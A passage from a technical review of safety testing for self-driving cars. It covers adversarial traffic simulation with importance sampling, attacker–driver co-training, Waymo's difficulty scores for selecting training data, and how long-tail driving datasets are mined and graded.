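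Uesato and colleagues recognise the problem and offer some protection against it. A predictor that learned from weak agents usually overestimates the danger of a starting condition, which is safer than underestimating it. Their humanoid predictor also gives higher scores to starting conditions unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run a random test alongside the guided one, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

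Only the random test avoids relying on the predictor at all, but it is slow. In the example, 500 random runs would have about a 40% chance of including a falling load and a 10% chance of including a crash caused by one. Exposing the error with any confidence would take thousands of random runs, or millions for failures as rare as a good driver's.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In the racing game, the track shape that the tester picks at the start determines most of the danger. On a real road, much of the danger comes from what other drivers do along the way. If a simulator updates each car ten times a second, a 30-second drive involves 300 decisions per car, and the weight for the whole drive is the product of the ratios for all of them:

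$W = \prod_{k} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$

where $u_k$ is what the other cars do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the traffic situation at that moment. If the tester distorts every decision slightly, so that each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 300 decisions is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. If each ratio is 1.1, it is about $3 \times 10^{12}$. An average of such numbers is useless. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions in many possible states.

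A University of Michigan team that included Feng, Sun and Liu avoided this problem by leaving almost every decision unchanged. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), they surround the car under test with simulated background cars that follow models of human driving built from large sets of recordings. At selected moments, one chosen background car may do something dangerous. Every other decision has a ratio of exactly 1, so it doesn't affect the weight.

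In the adversarial traffic, a formula called the criticality measure picks the background car and the dangerous manoeuvre. The formula gives a rough upper limit on the chance of a crash within the next second or so. The neural network outputs only the probability that the car will carry out the manoeuvre. If human drivers would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises this to once in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

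Training rewards the network for making the final estimate less noisy, not for causing as many crashes as possible. Most of the noise comes from crashes that the test produces too rarely compared with ordinary traffic, because these crashes get large weights. Training therefore gives each crash a penalty that grows with its weight, and the network can lower the total penalty by making the heavily weighted crashes more common in the test.

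#### Removing the uncritical moments

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost nothing on a simulated highway affects the chance of a crash. Feng and colleagues call a moment uncritical if no action by the background cars could change that chance, which means the textbook critic $Q(s,a)$ has the same value for every action $a$. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, deletes these moments from the training data and joins the remaining critical ones.

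In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the car under test to brake. This gave a car behind it room to change lanes 2.8 seconds later, and that lane change caused the collision. The 28 steps in between were uncritical. Removing them makes the two manoeuvres consecutive in the training data, so credit for the crash passes directly from the lane change to the cut-in.

To test the idea, the team trained a network to control the eight nearest cars and cause as many crashes as it could. The dense method discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. It learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning, identical in every other respect, got stuck at the beginning and never improved. This is the result expected from Liu and Feng's argument about noisy gradients.

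One variant of the full system underestimated the crash rate, even though it caused more and more crashes during training. In this variant, Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own training data by driving the background cars according to what it had learned so far. If the network never tried a certain manoeuvre, it could not learn that the manoeuvre caused crashes. Only crashes brought penalties, so training could also push the network to avoid the crashes that were difficult to evaluate. The team solved this problem by collecting the data with an unchanging rule, under which the selected car made its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

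#### Where the speed-ups come from

The main simulation used 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. The car under test crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial runs, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the adversarial results matched the ordinary ones in crash rate, crash type, impact speed and how close the near misses came. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million ordinary runs or 91,000 adversarial ones, about 2,100 times fewer.

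The saving was about 2,400-fold at a simulated copy of a German roundabout and 940-fold for complete 25-kilometre trips. The saving was still about 1,000-fold with a driving model the network had not trained against.

The 100,000-fold figure comes from the test tracks. Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving system Autoware, on a highway loop and in Mcity, the university's artificial town. The other cars existed only in a simulation synchronized with the real car, so nobody could get hurt. The crash-rate estimate settled to within 30% after 156 tests on the highway and 117 in the town. The team calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests at each site.

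These track tests had two important simplifications. The team used simpler traffic models, because the full models would still have needed around 10,000 loops, too many for a university group. The car also received the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so it could not miss a vehicle or mistake one for something else. The tests therefore covered its decisions but not its perception.

The University of Michigan's press release *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a thousandfold reduction in its headline, but 99.99% fewer test miles, a ten-thousandfold reduction, in its first sentence. The thousandfold figure is the best supported, since it held across several roads and two driving models with the full traffic models. All of these factors compare one simulated test with another rather than with driving on real roads.

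### Training the attacker and the driver together

Michigan's system measures how safe a given driver is, but its attacks may become outdated once the developer retrains that driver. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which alternates between training an attacker and a driver. The attacker generates paths for other traffic in scenes taken from real recordings, the driver practises against them using reinforcement learning, and the attacker then adapts to the improved driver.

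Earlier attackers were mostly designed to cause collisions. ADV-0's attacker is designed to lower the driver's whole reward, which also covers progress along the route and staying on the road, so it can find other failures, such as stalling at a junction. In one comparison, its attacks caused failures other than collisions in 21% of scenes, compared with 8% for attacks chosen only to cause collisions. Its attacks caused slightly fewer collisions, 51% compared with 57%.

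An attacker with no other constraint would simply ram the car. ADV-0 therefore weighs the harm a path does against how plausible the path is:

$P_{\text{adv}}(Y) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$

Here $P_{\text{prior}}(Y)$ is the probability that a model of ordinary traffic gives to path $Y$, $J(Y)$ is the total reward the driver collects when the other car takes that path, and $\tau$ sets how much harm counts, with smaller values giving it more weight. Suppose the other car stays in its lane with probability 0.99, in which case the driver's reward is 50, and cuts in with probability 0.01, in which case it is 40. With $\tau = 2$, the ten-point loss multiplies the odds of the cut-in by $e^{5}$, or about 148, so the attacker cuts in 60% of the time. If $\tau$ is close to zero, the attacker always chooses the most harmful path. Drivers trained against such an attacker did worse,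 probably because the attacks overwhelmed them before they had learned much.

#### The preference-learning step

A program cannot sample paths from this formula directly, because turning the right-hand side into probabilities would require adding it up over every possible path. ADV-0 avoids that sum by using preference learning, a technique that AI developers also use to tune chatbots on people's choices between two answers. ADV-0 calculates the choices instead of collecting them from people.

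For each scene, the current attacker proposes a set of paths. A short program estimates the driver's reward for each one, by laying the path over the routes that the driver recently took through the same scene and checking for overlaps. The program then forms pairs of paths that lie more than two metres apart and whose estimated rewards differ by more than 5 points. In each pair, the preferred path $Y_w$ is the one that is worse for the driver, and $Y_l$ is the other. Training adjusts the attacker to reduce

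$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G(Y_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)} - \log\frac{G(Y_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$

where $G$ is the attacker's probability for a path, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the original traffic model, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the attacker makes the harmful path more likely, relative to ordinary traffic, than the harmless one. The sum over every possible path is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels.

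The short program serves as a critic here, but it compares a new attack with the driver's earlier driving, so it ignores how the driver might have reacted. ADV-0 checked the program against 12,800 full simulations. When two paths differed clearly, the program ranked them correctly 80% of the time, and it picked the most harmful of 32 paths 61% of the time. That is probably good enough for training, which can tolerate some wrong labels, but it would be poor for measuring safety.

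#### What the guarantee requires

ADV-0 comes with a theorem about real traffic:

$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$

$J_{\text{real}}$ is the driver's expected reward in real traffic, and $J_{\text{adv}}$ is its reward against the attacker. $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of the total reward, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from the original traffic model and is zero if the two are identical. Roughly, a driver that does well against a fairly realistic attacker cannot do too badly in real traffic.

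The proof assumes that the original traffic model matches real traffic. If it doesn't, the inequality needs an extra term of unknown size to account for the mismatch. The paper applies the result to the long tail by assuming that rare events lie close to what the traffic model generates. It states that this covers events that are "rare but plausible" but not those foreign to the model, which would probably include a lorry shedding its load.

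The bound is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the fraction in front of $\sqrt{D}$ is about 140 times $V_{\max}$. The total reward cannot fall below $-V_{\max}$, so the bound adds no information unless $D$ is below about 0.0002. The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. If that is the $D$ in the theorem, the guaranteed minimum is more than 70 times worse than the worst possible result. The theorem gives a reason for keeping the attacker realistic, but it does not certify any driver ADV-0 has trained.

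According to a separate theorem, the alternating training converges to a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The theorem assumes that both sides optimise exactly in every round. The working program uses estimated rewards and a limited number of sampled paths, and its developers present the theorem as describing an idealised game.

#### Results in simulation

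The experiments used 500 nine-second recorded scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset in a simulator called MetaDrive. The developers trained drivers with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested them on the unmodified recordings and against four kinds of attack. Averaged across all algorithms and tests, drivers trained only on recordings crashed in 32.0% of scenes. The rate was 27.9% with an earlier adversarial method called CAT, 25.8% with ADV-0 without its preference-learning step, and 24.0% with the full ADV-0 method. Most of the improvement over training on recordings alone came from choosing harmful paths by their effect on the driver's reward, and preference learning added a little more.

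ADV-0 also lowered the crash rates of two existing planners that output trajectories, from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other. However, both planners kept less closely to the target speed.

The most relevant test used dangerous or unusual scenes that the developers picked from the recordings, with no generated attacks. When other traffic could react, drivers trained with ADV-0 had a near miss in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recordings alone. This is good evidence that training against generated attacks also helps in dangerous situations from real human driving, at least within the same simulator.

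But these drivers are weak. Even on the plain recordings, the ones trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9% of scenes. Some of those crashes may not be the driver's fault, since replayed cars cannot brake to avoid a collision, but a driver that crashes in about one scene out of six still has many common flaws for an attacker to find. The experiments do not test whether the method would help a driver that fails only once in millions of miles.

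### What the simulator leaves out

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the tester's scenes and the traffic model, but not for differences between the traffic model and real traffic. In the original example with only cut-ins, if real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is 3 in 10,000. The test will still estimate 1 in 10,000, and more runs will only narrow the margin of error around that wrong estimate.

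Feng and colleagues rebuilt the traffic model in their simulator, SUMO, because its standard drivers never crash, which would have made the test worthless. They argue that results in their simulated traffic can represent real-world safety because the traffic comes entirely from recordings of human driving. But recordings contain few reckless manoeuvres, so the model is probably least reliable for the behaviour that matters most to the estimate. Their experiments show that the accelerated test agrees with the slow test in the same simulator. Evidence from real driving is still needed to show whether either test matches safety on the road.

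A search can also find only failures that the simulator can represent. Uesato and colleagues' driver could hit a wall, but nobody else was on the track. In the Michigan highway simulations, a background car can speed up, slow down or change lanes, but it cannot drive the wrong way or drop a mattress. The study varied the road layout and the moving vehicles, and left conditions such as the weather for later work. ADV-0's driver senses its surroundings with a simulated 30-beam lidar, not with cameras. None of these systems could have found the failure in which a car mistakes a man on a ladder for part of a streetlight.

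Generative simulators such as Waymo's World Model can represent a much wider range of scenes. This helps a search for failures, which needs only scenes that could happen. It helps less with estimating risk, which also requires $p(x)$, the probability of each scene. For example, an engineer can generate an elephant on the road and test whether the car stops, but nobody knows how much weight to give the result in a risk estimate.

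For this reason, the methods are more reliable for finding faults and comparing versions of a driver than for estimating how often a car will crash. If two versions face the same simulated traffic, an error in the traffic model affects both, and much of it may cancel out. The comparison can still be wrong if the new version is worse at something the simulator leaves out. Developers can avoid part of the problem by training a model to predict which recorded scenes a planner will handle badly, because those scenes actually happened.

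## Waymo's difficulty model for choosing training data

In 2022, Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo trained a small network to score how difficult a recorded piece of driving would be for a planner. They used the scores to choose training data for a new planner. Their paper gives the sampling weights and the results of more than 20 ways of training, including some that made the driving worse.

Waymo's researchers had over five million ten-second segments of driving to choose from. Simulating the new planner on every segment would show which ones it fails, but the planner changes as it trains, so they would have to keep repeating the simulations. Scoring a segment with a small network takes far less computation.

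### How the model learned what is difficult

Waymo usually has several planners in development and tests each one by letting it control the car in simulations of recorded drives. Suppose a Waymo car waited behind a double-parked van in a recorded drive, but in the simulation a development planner pulls out and clips an oncoming car. That segment of the drive is labeled 1, as it would be for a near miss. It is labeled 0 if the planner gets past safely or if another road user causes the collision. Waymo runs these simulations anyway, so the labels required no extra driving.

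People labelled the failures used to train the difficulty model, as Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), who reused the model at Waymo, confirm in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. The model had 5,600 positive examples. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar model, called a challenge classifier, for which human labellers also found about 5,600 realistic collisions and close calls in 145,000 trajectories. An automatic count would have included crashes that happen only because a replayed car cannot brake.

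For each segment, a program draws two top-down images, which the network uses instead of raw sensor data. One shows the Waymo car's path, and the other shows the road layout and everyone else's paths. An encoder turns each image into an embedding and is trained to tell whether two images come from the same segment. To do this, it has to learn how a car's path relates to its surroundings. For example, a path that stops and then swings left fits a street with a parked van and a gap in the oncoming traffic better than it fits an empty road. A second, small network then turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1.

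The network's input does not include which planner was driving, and its labels came from several development planners in several areas, so it can only learn what tends to cause trouble for planners in general. If four planners handle a segment and a fifth crashes because of its own quirk, the four successes lower the score. Bronstein and colleagues call this score the segment's inherent difficulty.

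### Why the scores are not probabilities

The training set had 5,600 positive examples (failures) and 80,000 negative ones, so about one example in 15 was a failure. Failures were far rarer in the simulations, but Bronstein and colleagues cut the number of negatives by several orders of magnitude so that failures would make up a larger share of the training data.

Discarding negatives inflates the scores. If a segment's true probability of failure is $p$, and the developer keeps one negative in $d$, the network learns a score $s$ for which

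$\frac{s}{1-s} = d\,\frac{p}{1-p}$

For example, if $d$ is 1,000, a score of 0.5 means a true probability of about 0.1%. The scores for the planner's training data average 0.16, which as a probability would mean that planners cause a collision or near miss in about one in six ten-second segments. Bronstein and colleagues left the scores uncalibrated because fitting them to such a low failure rate is numerically unstable. The inflation does not affect the ranking, since a segment with a higher $p$ still gets a higher $s$.

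### Ten buckets and three ways to draw from them

The team sorted the segments by score and divided them into ten equal buckets, partly to make loading faster. The dataset was too big for memory and spread over many files, so fetching individual segments in any order would have been slow, but taking the next segment from one of ten queues is quick. The team could then draw from some buckets more often than others during training.

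The simplest scheme, Highest-10%, draws only from the hardest bucket.

Uniform-10% weights each bucket by the width of its score range. The easiest bucket runs from 0.001 to 0.019 and the hardest from 0.407 to 0.939, so the hardest supplies 57% of the training examples and the easiest 2%. The method is called "uniform" because, with very narrow buckets, all scores would appear equally often.

Geometric-schedule-10% begins with ordinary driving and shifts gradually towards difficult driving. After $t$ training steps, bucket $k$ has the weight

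$q_k(t) = (1 - m_k)\,\alpha^t + m_k$

where $m_k$ is the bucket's mean score and $\alpha$ is 0.999975. At the start, $\alpha^0 = 1$, so every bucket has a weight of 1 and the hardest one supplies a tenth of the examples. Its mean score is 0.573. After 200,000 steps, $\alpha^t$ has shrunk to 0.0067, and the weight of the hardest bucket is

$0.427 \times 0.0067 + 0.573 \approx 0.576$

The ten weights now add up to 1.67, so the hardest bucket supplies $0.576/1.67$, or about 34%, of the examples. Its share rises even though its weight has fallen, because the other weights have fallen further. The easiest bucket's weight drops from 1 to 0.02, and its share drops from 10% to about 1%.

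Only Highest-10% is independent of the exact scores, because the other two schemes use the scores as weights. Bronstein and colleagues say that the buckets make their whole method independent of them. If $d$ were 1,000 and the team had converted the scores to true probabilities, the hardest bucket would have supplied about 95% of the examples under Uniform-10% instead of 57%. The weights depend partly on how many negatives the team happened to discard, and nothing in the paper suggests that they are the best ones.

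### What the planner gained

The new planner learned by imitation. In one part of its training, it was rewarded for copying the recorded driver's action at each moment. In the other, it drove in simulation while a second network was trained to distinguish its driving from recorded driving. The training data came from over 14,000 hours of driving, recorded more than six months after the difficulty model's data. The team trained each version ten times from different random seeds, for 200,000 steps each time, and tested it on 20,000 randomly chosen segments, running each segment 16 times. Other road users followed their recorded movements.

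A run failed if the planner hit something, left the road or left its route. Progress is the distance the planner covered divided by the distance the recorded driver covered.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Highest-10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
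| Uniform-10% | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Geometric-schedule-10% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on ten times as much ordinary driving made no measurable difference, at least for this planner and this number of training steps, but the choice of driving made a large difference. The planner trained on the easiest tenth had nearly three times as many collisions as the one trained on everything. All three schemes that favoured hard segments reduced collisions, and the schedule had the fewest failures overall. The schedule's improvements over training on everything are about twice their standard error, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

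With the method, the rate of route failures fell by 14%, from 1.38% to 1.19%. The paper's abstract says that the method "increases route adherence by 14%", but adherence rose only from 98.6% to 98.8%, and a difference that small could be chance.

The planner's collision rate also rose steadily from the easiest bucket to the hardest. The difficulty model had never received any of this planner's runs, so this is good evidence that different planners share many of their difficulties. But Bronstein and colleagues report no precision or recall for the model, and they did not compare it with a simpler filter, such as a rule that drops the many recordings in which nobody else was moving. They acknowledge that such a rule might replace their model. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from finding dangerous scenes and how much from dropping empty ones.

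To check whether the gain depended on replayed traffic, the team tested the planners on busier scenes where some of the other vehicles could react. The Uniform-10% planner had collisions in 1.16% of segments, compared with 1.47% for the planner trained on a random tenth of the data. But it covered only 75.5% of the recorded distance, while the other planner covered 84.6%. The team did not find out why. A planner that covers less distance has fewer chances to hit anything, so caution may account for part of the lower collision rate.

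### Why hard scenes alone are not enough

Highest-10% and Uniform-10% did better than the schedule on the hardest segments. On easier segments, they did no better than a planner trained on a random tenth of the data, and often did worse, especially at keeping to the route and staying on the road. Easy segments were too rare in their training data. Much of driving is ordinary lane-keeping on quiet streets, and a planner that learns by imitation has to learn this from examples too.

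Two other experiments support this explanation. A planner trained on only the hardest 1% of the data failed in 3.66% of segments, a higher rate than a planner trained on all the data. Adding the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth lowered the failure rate to 2.94%, about the same as with the schedule, but used twice as much data.

Lu and colleagues later found that the harm from training only on hard segments depends on how the planner learns. They used the same difficulty model to select the hardest 1% and 10% of segments. Pure imitation did much worse when trained on the hardest 1% than on the hardest 10% or on everything. A planner that combined imitation with reinforcement learning still performed well when trained on the hardest 1%. Its reward was simply a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. This penalty trains the planner directly to keep its distance,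 which an imitator has to infer from many recordings. All their methods did best with the hardest 10%. On the most difficult test scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

### What a collision label leaves out

A segment gets the label 0 if the development planner hits nothing and comes close to nobody, even if it rolls through a stop sign or stops in the middle of a junction and holds up a line of cars. Bronstein and colleagues list traffic violations, lack of progress, and discomfort to passengers and other road users among the things a fuller difficulty model should predict. They would also like it to account for severity, since a scrape at walking pace and a crash at 40 miles per hour currently get the same label.

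This is worse than a gap in coverage because the sampling schemes use the label to choose training examples. If planners often break the law in a certain kind of scene but rarely crash there, the model learns to rate such scenes as easy. The schedule then cuts their share of the training examples, possibly from 10% to about 1%. A developer who trusted the score could therefore give the planner the least practice in the scenes where it breaks the law most often.

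Like collisions, route failures and departures from the road were more common in the harder buckets, though the correlation was weaker. That makes sense for failures that happen in the same crowded and complicated places as crashes. It is weaker evidence that the scores would predict violations such as rolling through a stop sign, which is most tempting when nobody is around. The team did not measure traffic violations.

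Bronstein and colleagues also suggest using the scores to find parts of a city where Waymo should collect more data, and to decide which sensor logs to keep. Deleting logs based on the scores is riskier than using the scores to set sampling weights, because a developer can correct a bad weight in the next training run but cannot recover a deleted log.

### Difficult for whom?

A general difficulty score averages over planners, while a developer mostly wants to know which situations the current planner handles badly. Bronstein and colleagues tested a compromise that kept the ten buckets but reset their weights every 1,000 steps according to the new planner's training loss in each bucket. In the most strongly weighted version, the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75% of the examples, so the general score largely matched the planner's own errors. This version had the lowest collision rate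 in the paper, 1.06%, but it was the best of 15 adaptive settings, so luck probably contributed to the result.

Waymo's researchers also tried adding the importance-sampling correction that testers use to estimate risk, and the collision rate rose to 1.99%. The correction restores the proportions of ordinary traffic, which the researchers had deliberately changed.

#### A predictor refitted to the current planner

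Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, dropped the general score. They used a library of 65,494 simulated scenes in which one to four cars attack the ego vehicle on a straight highway. The driver that originally faced these attacks had accidents in 81% of them. A different, untrained driver got through 62% safely, although an appendix says it had accidents in 62%. Under either figure, its accident rate was well below 81%, so many attacks that worked on the original driver did not work on this one.

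In each of ten rounds, the current driver drives through 4,096 randomly chosen scenes. A small network learns from the results to predict accidents, then scores every scene in the library. The driver then trains on 128 scenes, drawn with probability proportional to their scores. In a separate test, the network predicted the outcome correctly for 88.1% of new scenes, compared with 62% for always guessing the more common outcome.

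After training, the driver succeeded in 79.8% of the scenes, compared with 75.4% for training on random scenes and 77.5% for training only on scenes that the driver had just failed. Training in a fixed sequence of stages based on the initial difficulty scores reached only 73.0%, which was worse than training on random scenes. Outdated scores may explain this result, although the rigid stages could also have caused it.

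In the most direct test of whether the predictor adapts, Niu and colleagues deliberately made a trained driver less aware of cars ahead on its left. A car was in that position in 27.9% of the selected scenes, compared with 17.2% for the same driver without the fault, which showed that the predictor had detected the weakness from accident records alone.

A good driver, like DeepMind's finished agents, would fail too rarely for this approach to work. If it failed once in 100,000 scenes, 96% of rounds would contain no failures. Waymo avoided this problem by pooling failures from several planners.

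Other researchers tailor the scenes themselves to a specific planner. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving via Distilled Planner* (2026) takes two existing planners and describes attacks of the kinds each handled badly. After training on these attacks, both planners improved by about 1.5 points on side collisions, their worst category, and their ordinary driving got only slightly worse. The evidence for tailoring is mixed, though, because three less tailored methods did better for one of the planners in one open-loop test.

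#### Measures that need no crash labels

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared three ways to find important driving without simulating failures. The planners learned by reinforcement learning from more than 100,000 of Waymo's public recordings, without trying actions of their own during training. The first measure combined hand-written signs of difficulty, such as sudden braking and distance from the lane centre. The second was how much five simple imitators, trained on different parts of the data, disagreed about what to do. The third was how statistically rare the recorded driver's actions were. Guillen-Perez applied each measure both to single moments and to whole scenes, for six versions in total.

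The planner trained on uniformly sampled data had collisions in 16.0% of test scenes. When training favoured difficult single moments, the rate was 8.0% with the hand-written signs, 6.5% with rare actions and 5.5% with disagreement. When it favoured difficult whole scenes, the rates were 11.5%, 9.0% and 8.5%. The hand-written signs pick out what an engineer considers dangerous, rare actions pick out what made a human driver do something unusual, and disagreement picks out situations that are ambiguous for imitators. All three measures reduced collisions substantially, so for a weak planner the exact definition of difficulty may matter less than avoiding uniform sampling.

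The ranking at the top is less certain. Even with the stated 1,000 test scenes, rates of 5.5% and 6.5% would mean 55 and 65 collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the reported percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a test on 200 scenes but could also be due to rounding. The main text and the appendix also give different learning rates and different numbers of training steps, a million in one and 510,000 in the other. Guillen-Perez concludes that scoring whole scenes improves long-range planning, but in all three pairs the planner trained on single moments reached its goal more often.

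#### Hard but solvable

If training favours the scenes that the current planner is most likely to fail, impossible scenes will always rank near the top. For example, a planner with no warning and no room to move cannot learn to avoid a car that hits it from the side. Its predicted chance of success therefore stays near zero, and training keeps selecting the scene. Waymo's labels gave some protection against this because they counted only realistic failures attributable to the planner.

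Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, call a scene learnable if it is both solvable and hard for the current planner. They count a generated attack as solvable if a rule-based expert driver placed in the scene avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then used preference learning to steer the attack generator towards solvable scenes. The number of unsolvable attacks in their test fell from 606 to 20, while the average minimum time-to-collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained dangerous.

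A predictor estimates the current planner's probability of success, $\hat{p}$, in each scene, and scenes are drawn for training in proportion to $1-\hat{p}$. A scene with a 10% chance of success appears nine times as often as one with a 90% chance. The predictor identifies the current planner from what Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint, the planner's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed situations. It also receives the actions the planner would take at 20 moments from an earlier run of the scene, and estimates of how well those actions would turn out.

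The predictor was right 72.9% of the time. Of the 10% of cases it rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did fail. This second figure matters more for choosing hard scenes. Removing the fingerprint lowered the two figures only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%.

In ordinary traffic, the planner trained with the full method crashed in 11.8% of test scenes. When training used the same solvable attacks but different sampling, the crash rate was 14.8% for random sampling, 14.7% for sampling by a fixed measure of complexity and risk, and 14.9% for sampling based on the planner's past results. The full method also took 40.6% fewer steps than earlier adversarial training to bring the crash rate below 16%. The fixed measure did no better than random sampling, which is some evidence against general difficulty scores, but it was not a learned model like Waymo's. The test also had only 98 scenes, so a gap of three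 percentage points is about three scenes.

The definition of solvable also has a weakness, because the expert driver knows exactly where every other vehicle will be over the next few moments. If a car suddenly pulls out from behind a lorry, the expert can start braking before the car comes into view, so the scene counts as solvable. A real planner might be able to avoid the crash only by driving slowly past every lorry.

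## Waymo's long-tail dataset and its human-rated score

Collision records don't show how well a car drove when it hit nothing. Waymo had people grade several possible manoeuvres in the same scene for WOD-E2E, its 2025 dataset of rare situations, and used the grades to build a score for planners. Xu and colleagues describe the search for scenes and the grading in enough detail for outsiders to check them. Waymo has not described its production Critic in that much detail.

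"E2E" stands for end-to-end, meaning planners that turn camera images directly into a trajectory. The dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras, the car's recent path and a command to go left, right or straight. At that length, the clips total about 22 hours, although Xu and colleagues report about 12. Waymo released 2,037 clips for training, which have no grades, and 479 for validation. It withholds the last eight seconds of the other 1,505 for testing.

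### How Waymo found the scenes

Waymo's software automatically labels the objects, lanes and movements in its logs. Waymo wrote rules to search these labels for events such as a driver cutting in aggressively from the next lane, a cyclist losing control, or debris that could damage the car. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to search the database for specific unusual objects, and put the clips it found in a category called Spotlight. People then reviewed the results and discarded anything that was not a long-tail situation.

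Xu and colleagues measured the yield on one recent set of logs, which covered 6,391,012 miles. The automated search flagged 6,888 of them:

$\frac{6{,}888}{6{,}391{,}012} \approx 0.108\%$

Reviewers kept 30% of what the search flagged. That is about 2,066 miles, or 0.032% of the total, which Xu and colleagues round to "less than 0.03%". The contest page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives the frequency as less than 0.003%, but that figure is probably a misprint because it would mean under 192 miles.

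### What the search missed

The search had a precision of 30%, which is good for a search through ordinary driving. Reviewers had to watch only three or four flagged miles to find one worth keeping, compared with perhaps about 3,000 miles of unfiltered logs.

The search's recall is unknown, because nobody counted the rare situations in the 6,384,124 miles that it did not flag. If it found only half of the situations that reviewers would have accepted, those situations make up 0.06% of driving, not the published 0.03%. The published figure is therefore a minimum, and it depends on how strict Waymo's rules were.

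Waymo could put an upper limit on how much it missed by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged miles. Suppose reviewers watched 1,000 of them and found no rare situations. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 0.3% of the unflagged miles, or about 19,000 miles, could still contain one. Waymo found 2,066 such miles, so its recall could be as low as 10%. To show that recall was at least 50%, reviewers would have to watch about 9,300 miles without finding any. At 20 miles per hour, that is about 460 hours of driving, which a company of Waymo's size could review.

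The dataset probably misses some kinds of situation more than others. A rule about debris cannot flag a mattress that the labelling software failed to detect. Gemini can find objects that the labels leave out, but only if someone thinks to search for them. The dataset may therefore lack the events that Waymo's software perceives worst and those that fit none of its categories.

### A filter that depends on the car's reaction

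To build nuReasoning from Motional's logs, Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model for more of the search. They cut the logs into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds and showed Gemini 3.1 Pro one front-camera image per second. They prompted the model to describe the scene, summarise how the car moved, list anything unusual, and decide whether each unusual thing had changed the car's behaviour. The model then assessed danger and rarity and gave the clip a score from 1 to 10.

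The car's reaction largely determines that score. A clip gets 3 or 4 if it contains something unusual that did not affect the car, 5 or 6 if the car clearly slowed, yielded or stopped, and 7 or 8 if the car braked hard or made an evasive lane change. A 9 or 10 requires something like an imminent collision. Only clips that scored at least 5 went to human experts. In the finished dataset, 81.3% of clips have a score of 5 or 6, and 0.4% have 9 or 10.

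The experts' acceptance rate was about 82%, compared with 30% for Waymo's search. Gemini started from logs that engineers had already filtered, and the two teams defined a valid clip differently, so the difference does not show that Gemini filters better than Waymo's rules.

Huang and colleagues' rule excludes hazards that the car failed to detect. If a Motional car passed a man on a ladder without slowing down, Gemini should give the clip a 3 or 4, and no expert would see it. A clip of the car braking for an empty cardboard box could score higher. The rule can also exclude good driving, for example if the car was already going slowly enough to pass the ladder safely. The model gets only one forward-facing image per second, so it may miss a very brief event or a vehicle approaching from behind.

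The rule makes sense for the dataset's main purpose, training planners on the recorded driving. A planner trained on the ladder clip would learn to ignore people on ladders. But a developer looking for the car's mistakes would need to do the opposite and search for clips in which the car did not react to a danger. Many of those should be among the clips that Gemini scored 3 or 4, so reviewing a sample of clips with those scores would be a good start and would also give a first estimate of recall.

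A filter also determines the mix of events. Roadworks make up a large share of nuReasoning, partly because they are common in the logs and nearly always make a car change its behaviour. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, their planner's score on the dataset's own test fell from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also reduced the amount of training data, so they could not tell whether the drop came from the smaller share of roadworks or from having less data.

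### Using Gemini to measure rarity

To show that WOD-E2E contains rarer driving than other public datasets, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of each dataset's test clips. The model generated a score from 0 to 100, with reasons, from front-camera images. The rarest tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset scored well above the others at every level.

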